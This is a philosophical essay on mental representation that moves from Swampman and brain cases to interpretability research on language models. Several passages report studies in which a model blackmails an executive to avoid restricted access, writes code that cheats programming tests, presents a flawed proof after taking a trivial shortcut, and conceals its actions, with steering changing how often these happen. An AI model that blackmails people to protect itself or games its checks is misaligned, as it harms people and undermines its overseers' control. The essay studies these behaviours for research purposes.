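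In his 2022 paper, Papineau answers that Schulte takes too narrow a view of what unites a natural kind. The present structure of a frog's brain explains why its tongue reaches the fly, but not why frogs, bees and monkeys all contain states that guide behaviour in ways that suit their surroundings. Selection explains that similarity. Papineau's opponents can accept this explanation and still say that selection produced these states without being part of what makes them representations. He concedes that their theories can explain present behaviour as well as his can.

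### Shea on acquiring functions quickly

Shea accepts that a simple system without a history has no content when it first appears, but he thinks it can acquire content very soon afterwards. He compares two machines that form by accident. Catcher reaches out and catches moving objects. Misser reaches slightly too far to one side, so objects glance off the edge of its hand. Each reliably produces its outcome from many starting positions and adjusts if the object changes course.

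If content depended only on what a system now does reliably, Misser would succeed whenever it missed and fail when it caught an object by accident. If a random change inside Catcher made it behave like Misser, we could say either that Catcher now misrepresents where objects are, or that it has acquired a new goal and is achieving it. Shea argues that when Catcher has just been created, nothing makes one description better than the other. But if Catcher had already caught several objects, and feedback from these catches had fine-tuned its movements, catching would have become its task function. The change would then count as damage, and misrepresentation would explain the misses.

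In the same way, Swampman's MT cell soon comes to represent *upward movement*, although its firing meant nothing when the heron took off. The firing turns his eyes towards rising things, which helps him avoid branches and find food, and he learns from the results. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies Shea's reply to language models, which did not evolve but could acquire functions through training.

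A drawback of Shea's view is that the same process counts as representation on one occasion and not on another. A monkey that formed by accident might pick up its first grape and its tenth in the same way, but only the tenth would be a success that correct representation explains, even though the first is just as nourishing. Shea can answer that the first grasp has no history of benefits behind it, so there is less for content to explain. This makes his view coherent, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that getting food is a success whenever it happens.

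Shea also limits his claim to simple systems. He allows that a swamp human's conscious thoughts might have content from the start. Many people's intuitions about Swampman concern conscious thoughts, so Shea leaves these intuitions to another theory rather than rejecting them.

### What functional-role accounts say

On Block's account, Swampman's states have the same narrow content as Davidson's from the start, though they still need an external factor to connect them with herons and water. Harman would look to a state's normal context, but Swampman's states don't have one yet. On Egan's view, a scientist may describe the firing of Swampman's cell as representing *upward movement* if that is useful.

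Millikan argues that present dispositions can't connect Swampman's thoughts with particular things. One of his states can't mean *rabbit* just because he is disposed to enter it when rabbits are around, since he is also disposed to enter it when he sees a convincing mechanical rabbit at Disneyland. We can't rely on his actual encounters either, because he might mistake Davidson's wife for her sister. We therefore have to consider what he would do in other situations, and decide which situations count. If we let him borrow glasses, we have to decide whether he may also use telescopes and electron microscopes. We can't exclude a laboratory full of illusions on the grounds that conditions there are abnormal, because no conditions have ever been normal for Swampman.

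The obvious response is to define good conditions by what would benefit Swampman now. Some of Papineau's opponents do this by identifying functions with contributions to an organism's present flourishing. They could say that Misser is failing if it needs to catch food, whatever its past. Shea objects to basing functions on future benefits because these depend on the circumstances. In the swamp, we know where Swampman is and what he needs, so the objection is more serious for signals that he would use only in situations he has not yet met.

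Classifying organs by their history does have one clear advantage, because it covers parts that no longer work, such as the damaged pineal gland. If we classify organs by what they can do now, we include Swampman's "kidneys" but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, exclude those of many people on dialysis.

### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by disconnecting one hemisphere, or a large part of it, from the rest of the brain. They leave the tissue in place with its blood supply, so it stays alive, but it no longer receives signals from the senses or controls the body. The tissue has a normal history but none of the usual users outside it, which makes it in one way the reverse of Swampman. In 2020 Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether such tissue could be an "island of awareness", with experiences that nothing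 outside could influence or detect.

In 2025, Michele Colombo, Massimini and colleagues published recordings from ten children. While the children were awake, the cortex that surgery had disconnected produced slow waves like those of deep sleep, and these persisted for months or years after the operation. This is evidence that the tissue does not have a waking person's experiences, but it is not conclusive, because people woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams.

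Suppose a cell in the disconnected visual cortex fires, and that it used to respond to upright edges. Whether its signal still has a consumer depends on what counts as a consumer. The areas that used the cell's signals to guide the eyes and hands may be beyond the cut, but neighbouring areas still receive its output. On Millikan's theory, those neighbours can still have the function of helping the body deal with edges, even though they can't perform it now. Similarly, a beaver's slap on the water is still a danger signal when no other beaver is near. So the cell's firing can still mean *upright edge*, but it probably isn't true or false of anything, because the cell is no longer connected to any part of the scene.

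A functional-role theorist has less basis for assigning the firing a content. The firing still affects other cells, so it may count as used in Baker and colleagues' sense, but it can't contribute to the child's judgements or actions. The remaining pattern of connections can't determine what the firing is about either, just as the similarities among MT cells couldn't show which cell represented *upward*.

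The content might also fade with time. Some theorists hold that functions depend on recent selection, so on their view a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight. If connections in the isolated tissue persist for years without helping the child do anything, they may lose their learned functions in the same way. The usual signal may also not occur at all. During slow waves, large groups of cells become active and fall silent together, so a single cell's burst may not belong to the type that used to represent an edge.

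The loss is greater for a pain signal, because its users include the mechanisms that pull back a hand and protect an injury, and these can't respond to activity in disconnected cortex. The separation between signal and user is even clearer when researchers grow sensory neurons in a dish. These neurons can respond to capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, much as they would in the skin. On Millikan's theory, their firing could still mean *harmful heat*, because cells of this type evolved to send that signal to a nervous system. On a functional-role theory, it doesn't have that content, because no nervous system receives it.

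### Neurons that play a game

A culture can also be given a user for its signals. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues connected about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrodes stimulated the cells in a pattern that depended on the ball's position, and software moved the paddle according to the cells' activity. The cells received a brief, predictable stimulus when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of unpredictable stimulation when it missed. Cultures with this feedback kept the ball in play longer as a session went on, and did better than cultures without it.

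On Shea's theory, if the improvement was due to learning, a pattern of firing might come to represent the ball's position within minutes. The software acts as a consumer, since it uses the activity to move the paddle. But the cells receive only electrical pulses, and the difference between predictable and unpredictable pulses may have shaped their behaviour. The firing could therefore represent *unpredictable stimulation coming* instead. Tracking the ball is a way of avoiding such stimulation, so the choice between these contents resembles the choice between the disc and the next move in Othello-GPT. If someone switches off the game, the same firing may continue without moving a paddle.

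The disconnected cortex has a history but has lost much of its role, and the culture acquires a role and a history together. So neither gives Papineau the counterexample he would have to worry about, a real Swampman with the whole role and no history of selection.

### Could identical brains differ in experience?

According to representational theories of experience, an experience's content determines what it is like. Seeing red differs from seeing green because the two experiences represent different colours. If content depends on history, two physically identical brains could have different experiences. If Davidson and Swampman each burned a hand, both would cry out, but perhaps only Davidson would feel pain.

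Dretske accepted in 1995 that a creature without the right history has no experiences, because he held that experience depends on a kind of content that depends on history. The theory is consistent, but it has odd implications about time. If the relevant functions can come only from evolution, Swampman will never feel anything. If learning can supply them, his experience will begin at some point in his first hours or days, even though his brain need not change strikingly at that point.

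The opposing view is that experience depends only on the present physical state of the brain, so Swampman has experiences from the start, provided Davidson was having them when the lightning struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this is a problem for a historical theory of content. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, and that impression appears to have content.

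A teleosemanticist who accepts the opposing view can say that Swampman has the sensation even though nothing seems red to him, which is hard to make sense of. Or they can say that something does seem red to him, but that this seeming can't be true or false. The second claim fits the traditional idea that we can't be wrong about how things seem to us, but it conflicts with the view that we can be wrong about anything, including how things seem to us.

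Another option is to reject the representational theory and separate content from experience, as Papineau does when he says that Swamppeople might be conscious without having beliefs. A teleosemanticist who does this doesn't have to deny that Swampman can suffer. But an account of what a signal represents then won't explain what, if anything, it is like for the signal to occur.

### Phantom pain

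Many people who lose a hand feel pain in the missing hand, often burning or cramping. On a common representational theory, a pain represents damage or disturbance in a part of the body. Phantom pain then has roughly the content *damage in the hand*, and it is inaccurate because there is no hand. The person still feels the pain, since feeling a pain does not depend on its being accurate.

Phantom pain gives the representational theory some support. The pain seems to be in the missing hand, and the theory can explain this by saying that the experience represents a hand. But someone who thinks experience depends on the present state of the brain can explain it too, since the brain's map of the hand can survive an amputation. The case doesn't settle which theory is right, because an amputee has both the usual kind of history and the brain activity.

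Some philosophers think that pain is an instruction, such as *protect your hand*, rather than a report. On this view, phantom pain is an instruction that no one can carry out, which may be partly why it is so distressing, but it isn't false.

We need other cases to separate whether a signal has content from whether it is felt. Under general anaesthesia, cells in a patient's spinal cord still respond to the surgeon's knife. On a theory of selected functions, their firing accurately represents damage, though the patient presumably feels nothing.

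| Case | Does the signal have a content, on a theory of selected functions? | Is it accurate? | Is anything felt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone burns her hand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An amputee's missing hand hurts | Yes | No | Yes |
| A surgeon cuts an anaesthetised patient | Yes | Yes | Presumably not |
| Capsaicin excites sensory neurons in a dish | Arguably | No | Presumably not |
| Swampman burns his hand in his first second | No | Neither accurate nor inaccurate | Dretske: no. If experience depends on present brain state: yes |

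Inferring suffering from a signal therefore takes two steps, one from the firing to a content such as *damage* and another from that content to a feeling. The second step fails for the anaesthetised patient, and it would need just as much defence for a vector that researchers associate with fear in a language model. Showing that a signal is false doesn't rule out suffering, as phantom pain shows. Nor does showing that it has no content, unless we also accept a theory like Dretske's. If experience depends only on the present state of the brain, Swampman's first burn hurts as much as Davidson's would have, whether or not his neurons represent anything.

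## Features of language models outside their usual context

In steering, researchers switch on a feature of a language model by adding a vector to the model's activations, much as they can make an MT cell fire with a current. A network is easier to study than a brain because researchers can record every activation, run the same text twice and copy a state from one run into another. But to know whether a feature keeps its content under steering, they first have to find out what it represents without steering.

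### Labels from the strongest triggers

A large model has too many features for people to inspect one by one, so researchers run a large collection of text through the model, find the passages where each feature fires most strongly, and ask another language model to describe what those passages have in common. The description becomes the feature's label. Neuronpedia, a public directory, lists such labels, and other researchers rely on them when they audit or steer a model.

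The procedure bases a feature's content on its typical trigger, as Hubel and Wiesel did for cells in the visual cortex, but the strongest triggers may not be the most common ones. Suppose a feature fires at strength 10 on threats of legal action and at strength 3 on any expression of worry. Suppose also that, in a million passages, 20 contain legal threats and 2,000 contain only worry. Anyone who read just the 20 strongest passages would label the feature "legal threats", although 99% of its firings are on passages without one.

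The label also depends on which texts the researchers collect. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied an early language model from Google. The sentences in a dataset that most excited a neuron often shared an obvious pattern, so the neuron seemed to encode a single simple concept, but the pattern was often different in another dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. The content of a stimulated MT cell similarly depended on which trials we counted.

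Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether labels carry over from one language or script to another. Serbian suits this purpose because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a simple rule converts one into the other without changing a word. Karne ran 300 sentences through Google's Gemma 3 27B in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. The test covered features that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described a subject and not a language or style. If the labels are right, these features should also fire on the Serbian versions. They often didn't, especially in the model's later layers:

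| Version of the sentence | Features that failed to fire at layer 16 | At layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on every version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic. Karne chose features that fired on English and Russian, which inflates the figures for those languages. The choice didn't favour either Serbian alphabet, so the gap between the two alphabets is the more reliable result. Karne suggests that the features work best on forms of text that were common in training.

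A theorist who defines content by typical triggers might change the label to *Olympic athletes, in languages common on the web*. One who defines it by selected function can keep the old label and say that the feature performs its function badly on text that was rare in training. Both expect the misses, so Karne's results don't favour either. A miss also doesn't have to be a misrepresentation. The feature's failure to fire misrepresents the text only if later layers use it as a sign that the text isn't about athletes, and another, more general feature may be firing in its place.

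### Stricter tests

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that part of a language model represents a property of its input. The part's activations must carry information about the property. The model must use that information in its task, so that removing it makes the model perform worse. The part must also be able to misrepresent the input, so that if researchers give it the activations that normally go with a different property, the model behaves as if the input had that property.

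The first two criteria resemble Levels 1 and 3 of Baker and colleagues' scheme. The third uses out-of-context firing as the test of whether a state represents anything. A label based on the inputs that most strongly activate a feature addresses only the information criterion.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects this kind of test to a general account of when a network carries out a computation. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's states has the same effects as changing the corresponding variables in the algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think one of its states holds the sum of the first two. Given 1, 2 and 3, it answers 6. Given 4, 5 and 6, it answers 15, and the state should hold 9. We then give it 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace the state with the one from the other run:

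- If the state holds the sum of the first two numbers, the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12.
- If the state holds only the second number, it should answer 1 + 5 + 3 = 9.
- If later layers ignore the state, it should still answer 6.

If the model answers 12, and the same pattern holds across many pairs of inputs, that is good evidence that later layers treat the state as the sum of the first two numbers. The result also satisfies Harding's third criterion, because the copied state represents a sum of 9 when the first two numbers add up to 3.

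The test is too easy to pass if we allow any method of reading a variable from the network's states. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a complicated enough method can match any network to any algorithm. Researchers therefore have to restrict the method, for example to directions in activation space, and justify the restriction.

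### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Labelling starts with a feature and looks for a description. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with descriptions and looked for vectors. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from their employer, Anthropic, and built the vectors in four steps:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "afraid" and "calm", and had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each word, or 205,200 in all. The instructions forbade the model to use the word itself or a direct synonym.
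2. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion, leaving out the opening of each story, where the emotion might not yet be clear.
3. They subtracted the average over all 171 emotions, to remove what the stories had in common.
4. They ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the main directions in which its activations varied, and removed those directions from every vector.

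The researchers measure how active an emotion is by comparing the model's activations with that emotion's vector. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user mentions taking a painkiller for back pain, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the stated dose rises to dangerous levels, although the rest of the message stays the same. In a related test, the user reports feeling great after taking the drug and asks for more. The "terrified" vector is more active when the dose is 8,000 milligrams than when it is 1,000, even though the user expresses no fear.

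Emotion vectors also fire for different characters in turn. In one test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns that an executive named Kyle is about to restrict its access and is having an affair. The "desperate" vector rises when the model reads Kyle's plea to a colleague to keep the affair secret. It rises again when the model, in its own reasoning, notes that seven minutes remain and decides to blackmail Kyle.

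Sofroniew and colleagues extracted more vectors from dialogues to separate the speakers. They found one set for the current speaker's emotions and a nearly unrelated set for the other party's. It made little difference whether the speaker was the user, the assistant or someone called "Person 1". The vectors from the stories were closer to the set for the current speaker.

Just before the assistant replies, the vectors seem to reflect the reply more than the user's mood. Sofroniew and colleagues measured them at the colon after "Assistant" that precedes the reply. These values correlated with the values during the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for values at the end of the user's message.

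They also looked for a vector that tracks a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation, whether or not it matters at that moment. One candidate identified hidden emotions in their test dialogues 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated it most strongly had little emotional content, so they doubted that it tracked the speaker's emotion. Examining what activates a vector most strongly can therefore reveal that its label is wrong, although the same method can also produce wrong labels.

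### What steering changed

Sofroniew and colleagues measure steering strength as a fraction of the average length of the model's activation vectors at the same layer. The table gives results at a strength of 0.05 for one blackmail scenario and for a programming task that the model could complete only by cheating, by writing code that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. The blackmail results come from an early version of the model because the final version too often recognises the scenario as a test.

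| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time with "desperate" subtracted at a strength of 0.1, and about 70% of the time with it added at the same strength.

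Steering also changed the model's choices between activities. Sofroniew and colleagues gave it pairs from a list of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. The steering strength was 0.5, ten times that in the table.

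Adding a little "anger" increased blackmail, but adding a lot made the model expose the affair to the whole company, which left it with no leverage. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Adding "desperate" could make the model cheat without any sign of desperation in its writing.

Sofroniew and colleagues say the model has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person with the emotion and depend on internal representations of it. They don't claim that the model feels anything. They note that human emotions involve a body, usually last for some time and belong to one person's point of view, while the model's emotion vectors track whichever emotion matters to the next few words and are used for every character. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, also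 says the results don't show whether language models have experiences. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that functional emotions don't amount to emotional character, which would require bodily regulation, continuity over time and an integrated model of oneself.

One comparison by Sofroniew and colleagues assumes that a vector's content stays the same through further training. They applied the same vectors to the model before and after it was trained as an assistant, to find out how that training changed its emotional responses. The training seemed to make the model more "brooding" and less "playful". But if it had also changed what the vectors represent, the measurements would need a different description. The researchers state this assumption and say their results support it.

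### Replications on open models

Other researchers have repeated parts of the study on models with public weights, and most found the same general arrangement of the vectors. In Claude, the direction in which the vectors vary most runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and correlates with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.81. The next direction runs roughly from mild to intense emotions and correlates with human ratings of intensity at 0.66.

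Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used Gemma 2 27B before any training as an assistant, so the emotion vectors can't depend on that role. The correlation for pleasantness was 0.72. The correlation for intensity reached 0.67, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. Part of the vectors' arrangement was already present in the fixed lists of numbers that stand for single words before the model processes them. An arrangement that mirrors human emotions is therefore weak evidence of anything that works like an emotion.

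Hollowell also examined where in a text each vector peaks. At least 52% of the vectors peaked on pieces of text that can't express a concept by themselves. Even when a document contained the vector's own emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. The labels may still be right. Hollowell cites earlier work showing that models collect information about sentiment at neutral places such as punctuation marks and names, so a vector that peaks at a full stop may represent the emotion in the sentence before it. But a researcher who looks only at the word where a feature peaks could easily give it the wrong label.

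*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found that layer depth made a large difference. The correlation for pleasantness peaked at 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. In Apertus it stayed near zero through the first half of the network, while in Gemma it was strong early on, then fell sharply soon after layer 16 of 42. The correlation for intensity depended on which model had written the stories, reaching 0.45 with Gemma's stories and no more than 0.21 with those by Apertus.

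The steering results have been harder to reproduce. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the preference experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. As in Claude, pleasant vectors tended to be active for activities the model preferred, but steering with them had the reverse effect. In Claude, the more strongly a vector's activation correlated with preference, the more steering with it raised an activity's score (a correlation of 0.85). In Llama that correlation was −0.962, and only 3 of 35 vectors moved scores in the expected direction. The changes were also tiny. Adding the "content" (contented) vector lowered scores by 4.6 points, and adding the "hostile" vector raised them by 0.7.

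Hong suggests that pleasant vectors make Llama reject unsafe activities so strongly that the average score falls. This is possible, but Hong steered at a single layer, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues steered at several, and Hong's report has not been peer reviewed. If the reversal is real, the "hostile" vectors in Claude and Llama represent the same thing when content is assigned by what triggers them, but different things when it is assigned by their effects on preference.

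*Gemotions*, an unreviewed project on Gemma 4 31B, repeated the blackmail test with 100 trials per condition. The model blackmailed in 86% of trials without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 91% with "calm" subtracted and 82% with "calm" added. These differences go in the same direction as Claude's, but even the largest, between 91% and 82%, falls just short of statistical significance. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behaviour in every model tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters, although Anthropic's way of extracting vectors didn't sort the emotions by pleasantness in any of them.

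### An "afraid" vector in the assistant's turn

In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' transcripts, a user sends a message full of meaningless technical jargon. The "afraid" vector becomes active while the model is reasoning about how to answer and considers whether the user might be confused or unwell. They suggest that the vector represents the assistant's concern for the user, though it could represent any of at least three things.

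Two observations count against the idea that the vector represents fear as a topic, as a feature for cooking might fire on a recipe. The first is that nobody in the transcript mentions fear. The second comes from an experiment on negation. In early layers, the vectors are active whether a user reports feeling an emotion or denies it. By the late layers, they have dropped to almost nothing after a denial, even though someone who says "I'm not afraid" is still talking about fear.

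A fear vector might instead represent that the character who is speaking is afraid. On this reading, the model keeps track of characters as a novelist does, and the assistant is one of them. This explains why the same vectors are used for the user, the assistant and "Person 1", and why they change when the speaker changes. The vector is accurate if the character is afraid, whether or not the network producing the text is.

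Alternatively, the vector might be a state that works as fear within the system. A person who is afraid of a dog represents the dog as dangerous, and this makes her cautious. She doesn't ordinarily represent her own fear. If the vector has a similar role, its content is *danger*, and it should arise from threats and change how the model behaves. The painkiller results fit this reading, as does the finding that adding "afraid" made the model's replies harsher. But the vector doesn't have the whole role of human fear, since it doesn't persist and is equally active for a character in a story.

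These contents make different firings accurate:

| When the "afraid" vector is active | *Fear is the topic* | *The speaker is afraid* | *There is danger* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant calmly explains what a phobia is | True | False | False |
| The assistant writes the lines of a child who is frightened by a shadow | True | True | False |
| The assistant replies with alarm to a user who has taken an overdose | False | True | True |
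| A researcher adds the vector while the assistant formats a spreadsheet | False | False, unless the reply becomes fearful | False |

The exception in the last row has no counterpart in the MT experiments. Applying a current to MT doesn't make anything in the scene rise, but adding a vector to a model can change the text that the vector represents. If the vector represents how the speaker is about to sound, adding it can make the speaker sound that way. The vector may then be closer to an instruction, such as *reply fearfully*, than to a prediction. The correlation of 0.87 between the vector's activity at the colon and in the reply fits either reading. But neither explains why adding the "desperate" vector could increase cheating while the writing stayed calm. A state that works like desperation might change what the model does in this way without changing how it sounds.

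Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the model may instead represent kinds of situation, such as having few options or being watched. The emotion vectors may track these situations only because people describe them in emotional language. Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The "desperate" vector rose as that model worked on a proof it couldn't complete, then fell when the model settled on a trivial approach. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks these positive emotions are hard to explain if the vectors are functional emotions, since the model had achieved nothing.

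The argument is weaker than it looks, because people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. If satisfaction represents success, this was a misrepresentation. Peiris makes a stronger, more general point that building vectors from stories about emotions will pick out any direction that goes with emotional situations, so the method can't show that the vectors represent the emotions themselves. Peiris suggests measuring the emotion vectors while the model conceals something it has done, which Anthropic had already analysed using other features. If the emotion vectors did not change while features for concealment were strongly active, emotions would not be driving that behaviour.

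### Asking a model about an added vector

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models notice vectors added to their activations. To obtain a vector for a word such as "bread", he recorded the model's activations as it was about to answer a request to talk about bread, and subtracted its average activations for other words. He added the vector during a conversation that didn't mention bread, in which he told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

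When Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the added concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an added vector, it never claimed to detect one. That result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%. Models not trained as assistants often raised false alarms and did no better than chance overall.

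Naming the concept is weak evidence by itself, because adding a vector for bread makes a model more likely to mention bread anyway. But the model also reported an unusual thought before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. This suggests that something in the model responds to the disturbance, and that later layers still process the vector as a representation of bread. The other 80% of trials don't show that the vector lacked content, because a vector can influence what a model writes even when the model can't report it, just as brain activity can influence what people do without their being able to report it.

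The ability may be narrow. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) also obtained a rate of 20% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but the model did badly when they changed the question, for example by asking it to choose the added concept from a list. It was better at judging the vector's strength, choosing correctly among four levels up to 70% of the time. A model might therefore detect that something has disturbed its activations without identifying what the added vector represents.

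In another of Lindsey's experiments, an added vector seemed to act as a false memory. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked the model whether it had meant to say the word. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he also added the vector for bread to the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it sometimes made up a reason. If the model used the vector as a record of what it had been about to say, that record was false. The mice that came to fear box A couldn't answer questions like this, so it was harder to tell what the light had made them remember.

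### Activations that never occur naturally

These experiments show that a feature keeps its content only if the altered activations still resemble those the network normally produces, a condition that was also in doubt for stimulated brain cells. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often push activations outside their range on ordinary input. Some of these changes are harmless because later layers ignore the unusual part. Others activate pathways that ordinary input never uses, so the network's behaviour reflects those pathways rather than what the feature normally does.

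The strengths that Sofroniew and colleagues used can be compared roughly with the natural range of their vectors. They measure a vector's activity by its cosine similarity with the model's activations, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. According to Hong, the values in the original study ran from about −0.08 to 0.08 as doses and other quantities in the prompts varied. If the activations start at right angles to the vector, adding it at a strength of *s* produces a similarity of

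*s* / √(1 + *s*²).

Steering at a strength of 0.05 gives 0.05, which is within the range these prompts produced. A strength of 0.1 gives 0.10, slightly above the range, and a strength of 0.5 gives 0.45, more than five times its upper end. The most emotional texts may go higher than these prompts did, and the preference experiment used other layers. Even so, the changes in blackmail at 0.05 are better evidence of what the vectors ordinarily do than the changes in preference at 0.5. Strange side effects can also be a warning. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steering with emotions made some models produce Chinese text or emoji.

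*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how an unnatural state can also pass tests of both information and use. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 when the text describes danger and −1 when it doesn't, but later layers ignore it. The second controls how cautious the reply is, but it is always 0 on ordinary text. The model therefore never uses this layer's information about danger.

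Activity along the direction halfway between the two units is 0.71 for dangerous text and −0.71 for safe text, so it perfectly distinguishes the two. To test whether the model uses this information, a researcher runs a safe text, for which the units are at (−1, 0), and changes the activity along the halfway direction from −0.71 to 0.71. This adds 1 to each unit, so the new state is (0, 1). The second unit is now on, and the reply becomes cautious. The researcher might conclude that the direction represents danger and that the model acts on it. This would be a mistake, because the information about danger came from the first unit, while the caution came from the second, which never takes the value 1 when the model reads ordinary text.

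A theorist of selected functions can reject this result, because training could not have selected for what the second unit does at a value of 1. A functional-role theorist would find it harder to reject, because the unit is disposed to make replies cautious when someone turns it on. She would have to count only the dispositions that matter for ordinary text, which again requires a way to specify which conditions are normal.

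Copying whole states between natural runs, as in the example of the three numbers, avoids some of these problems. To test the "afraid" vector, researchers could take the layer's full state just before the model replies to a user who has taken an overdose, and copy it into a conversation about a safe dose. In the example with two units, this would replace (−1, 0) with (1, 0), and the reply would not change. The model produces the copied state in a natural run, although that state might still be unusual alongside the rest of the new conversation. If the reply became more cautious, researchers could repeat the test with the activity along the "afraid" vector set back to its level for the safe dose. If the reply then changed less, that would suggest that this vector, rather than something else in the copied state, carried the warning.
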